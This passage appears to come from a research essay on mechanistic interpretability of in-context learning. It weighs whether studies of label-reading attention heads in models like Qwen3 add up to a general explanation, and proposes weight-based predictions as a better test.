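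Researchers could narrow the gap by repeating the original behavioural tests on open models, with the same datasets and numbers of demonstrations, and then intervening on the models as they process those prompts. If Qwen3-8B keeps its accuracy with random labels, for example, a circuit for those prompts would explain a real instance of the finding. It wouldn't establish how GPT-3 did it, which nobody outside OpenAI can determine without access to the weights.

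### Whether narrow studies add up

There is a reasonable case that the proposed mechanisms fit together into one account. Separate teams have found that label tokens store information about the sentences before them, that later heads read those tokens, and that some of these heads favour recent labels. When Gao and Gao searched the middle layers of Qwen3-4B for heads they had missed, they found eight, all resembling types they already knew. Four attended to repeated labels, two to the query and two to the arrows in the demonstrations. Researchers can therefore look for parts that earlier studies found, and extending the account to more classes or longer texts may mostly take more work of the same kind.

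But the list of heads also grew from 67 to 79, and then to 189, or 16 per cent of all the heads in the model, when Gao and Gao added word labels. If ten classes or a new format each add another hundred, the list will do little to help predict the next case. The types are also so broad that almost any newly found head will fit one of them, since most heads that matter at the last arrow are likely to attend to labels, the query, earlier arrows or the first token. Studies that use different models, scores and replacement values are also hard to combine. Quirke cites Lan and colleagues (2026), who argue that inconsistent methods have already produced conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour.

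A growing list of heads would be less of a problem if researchers could predict which ones to add. Gao and Gao expected that, with word labels, at most ten more heads would matter in the last eight layers, but they found 37. Before running any prompts, a better test would use the weights to predict which heads can copy a given word and estimate how much removing those heads would reduce performance. If a second team found the same heads and similar effects with its own prompts, the narrow studies would be adding up to an explanation.
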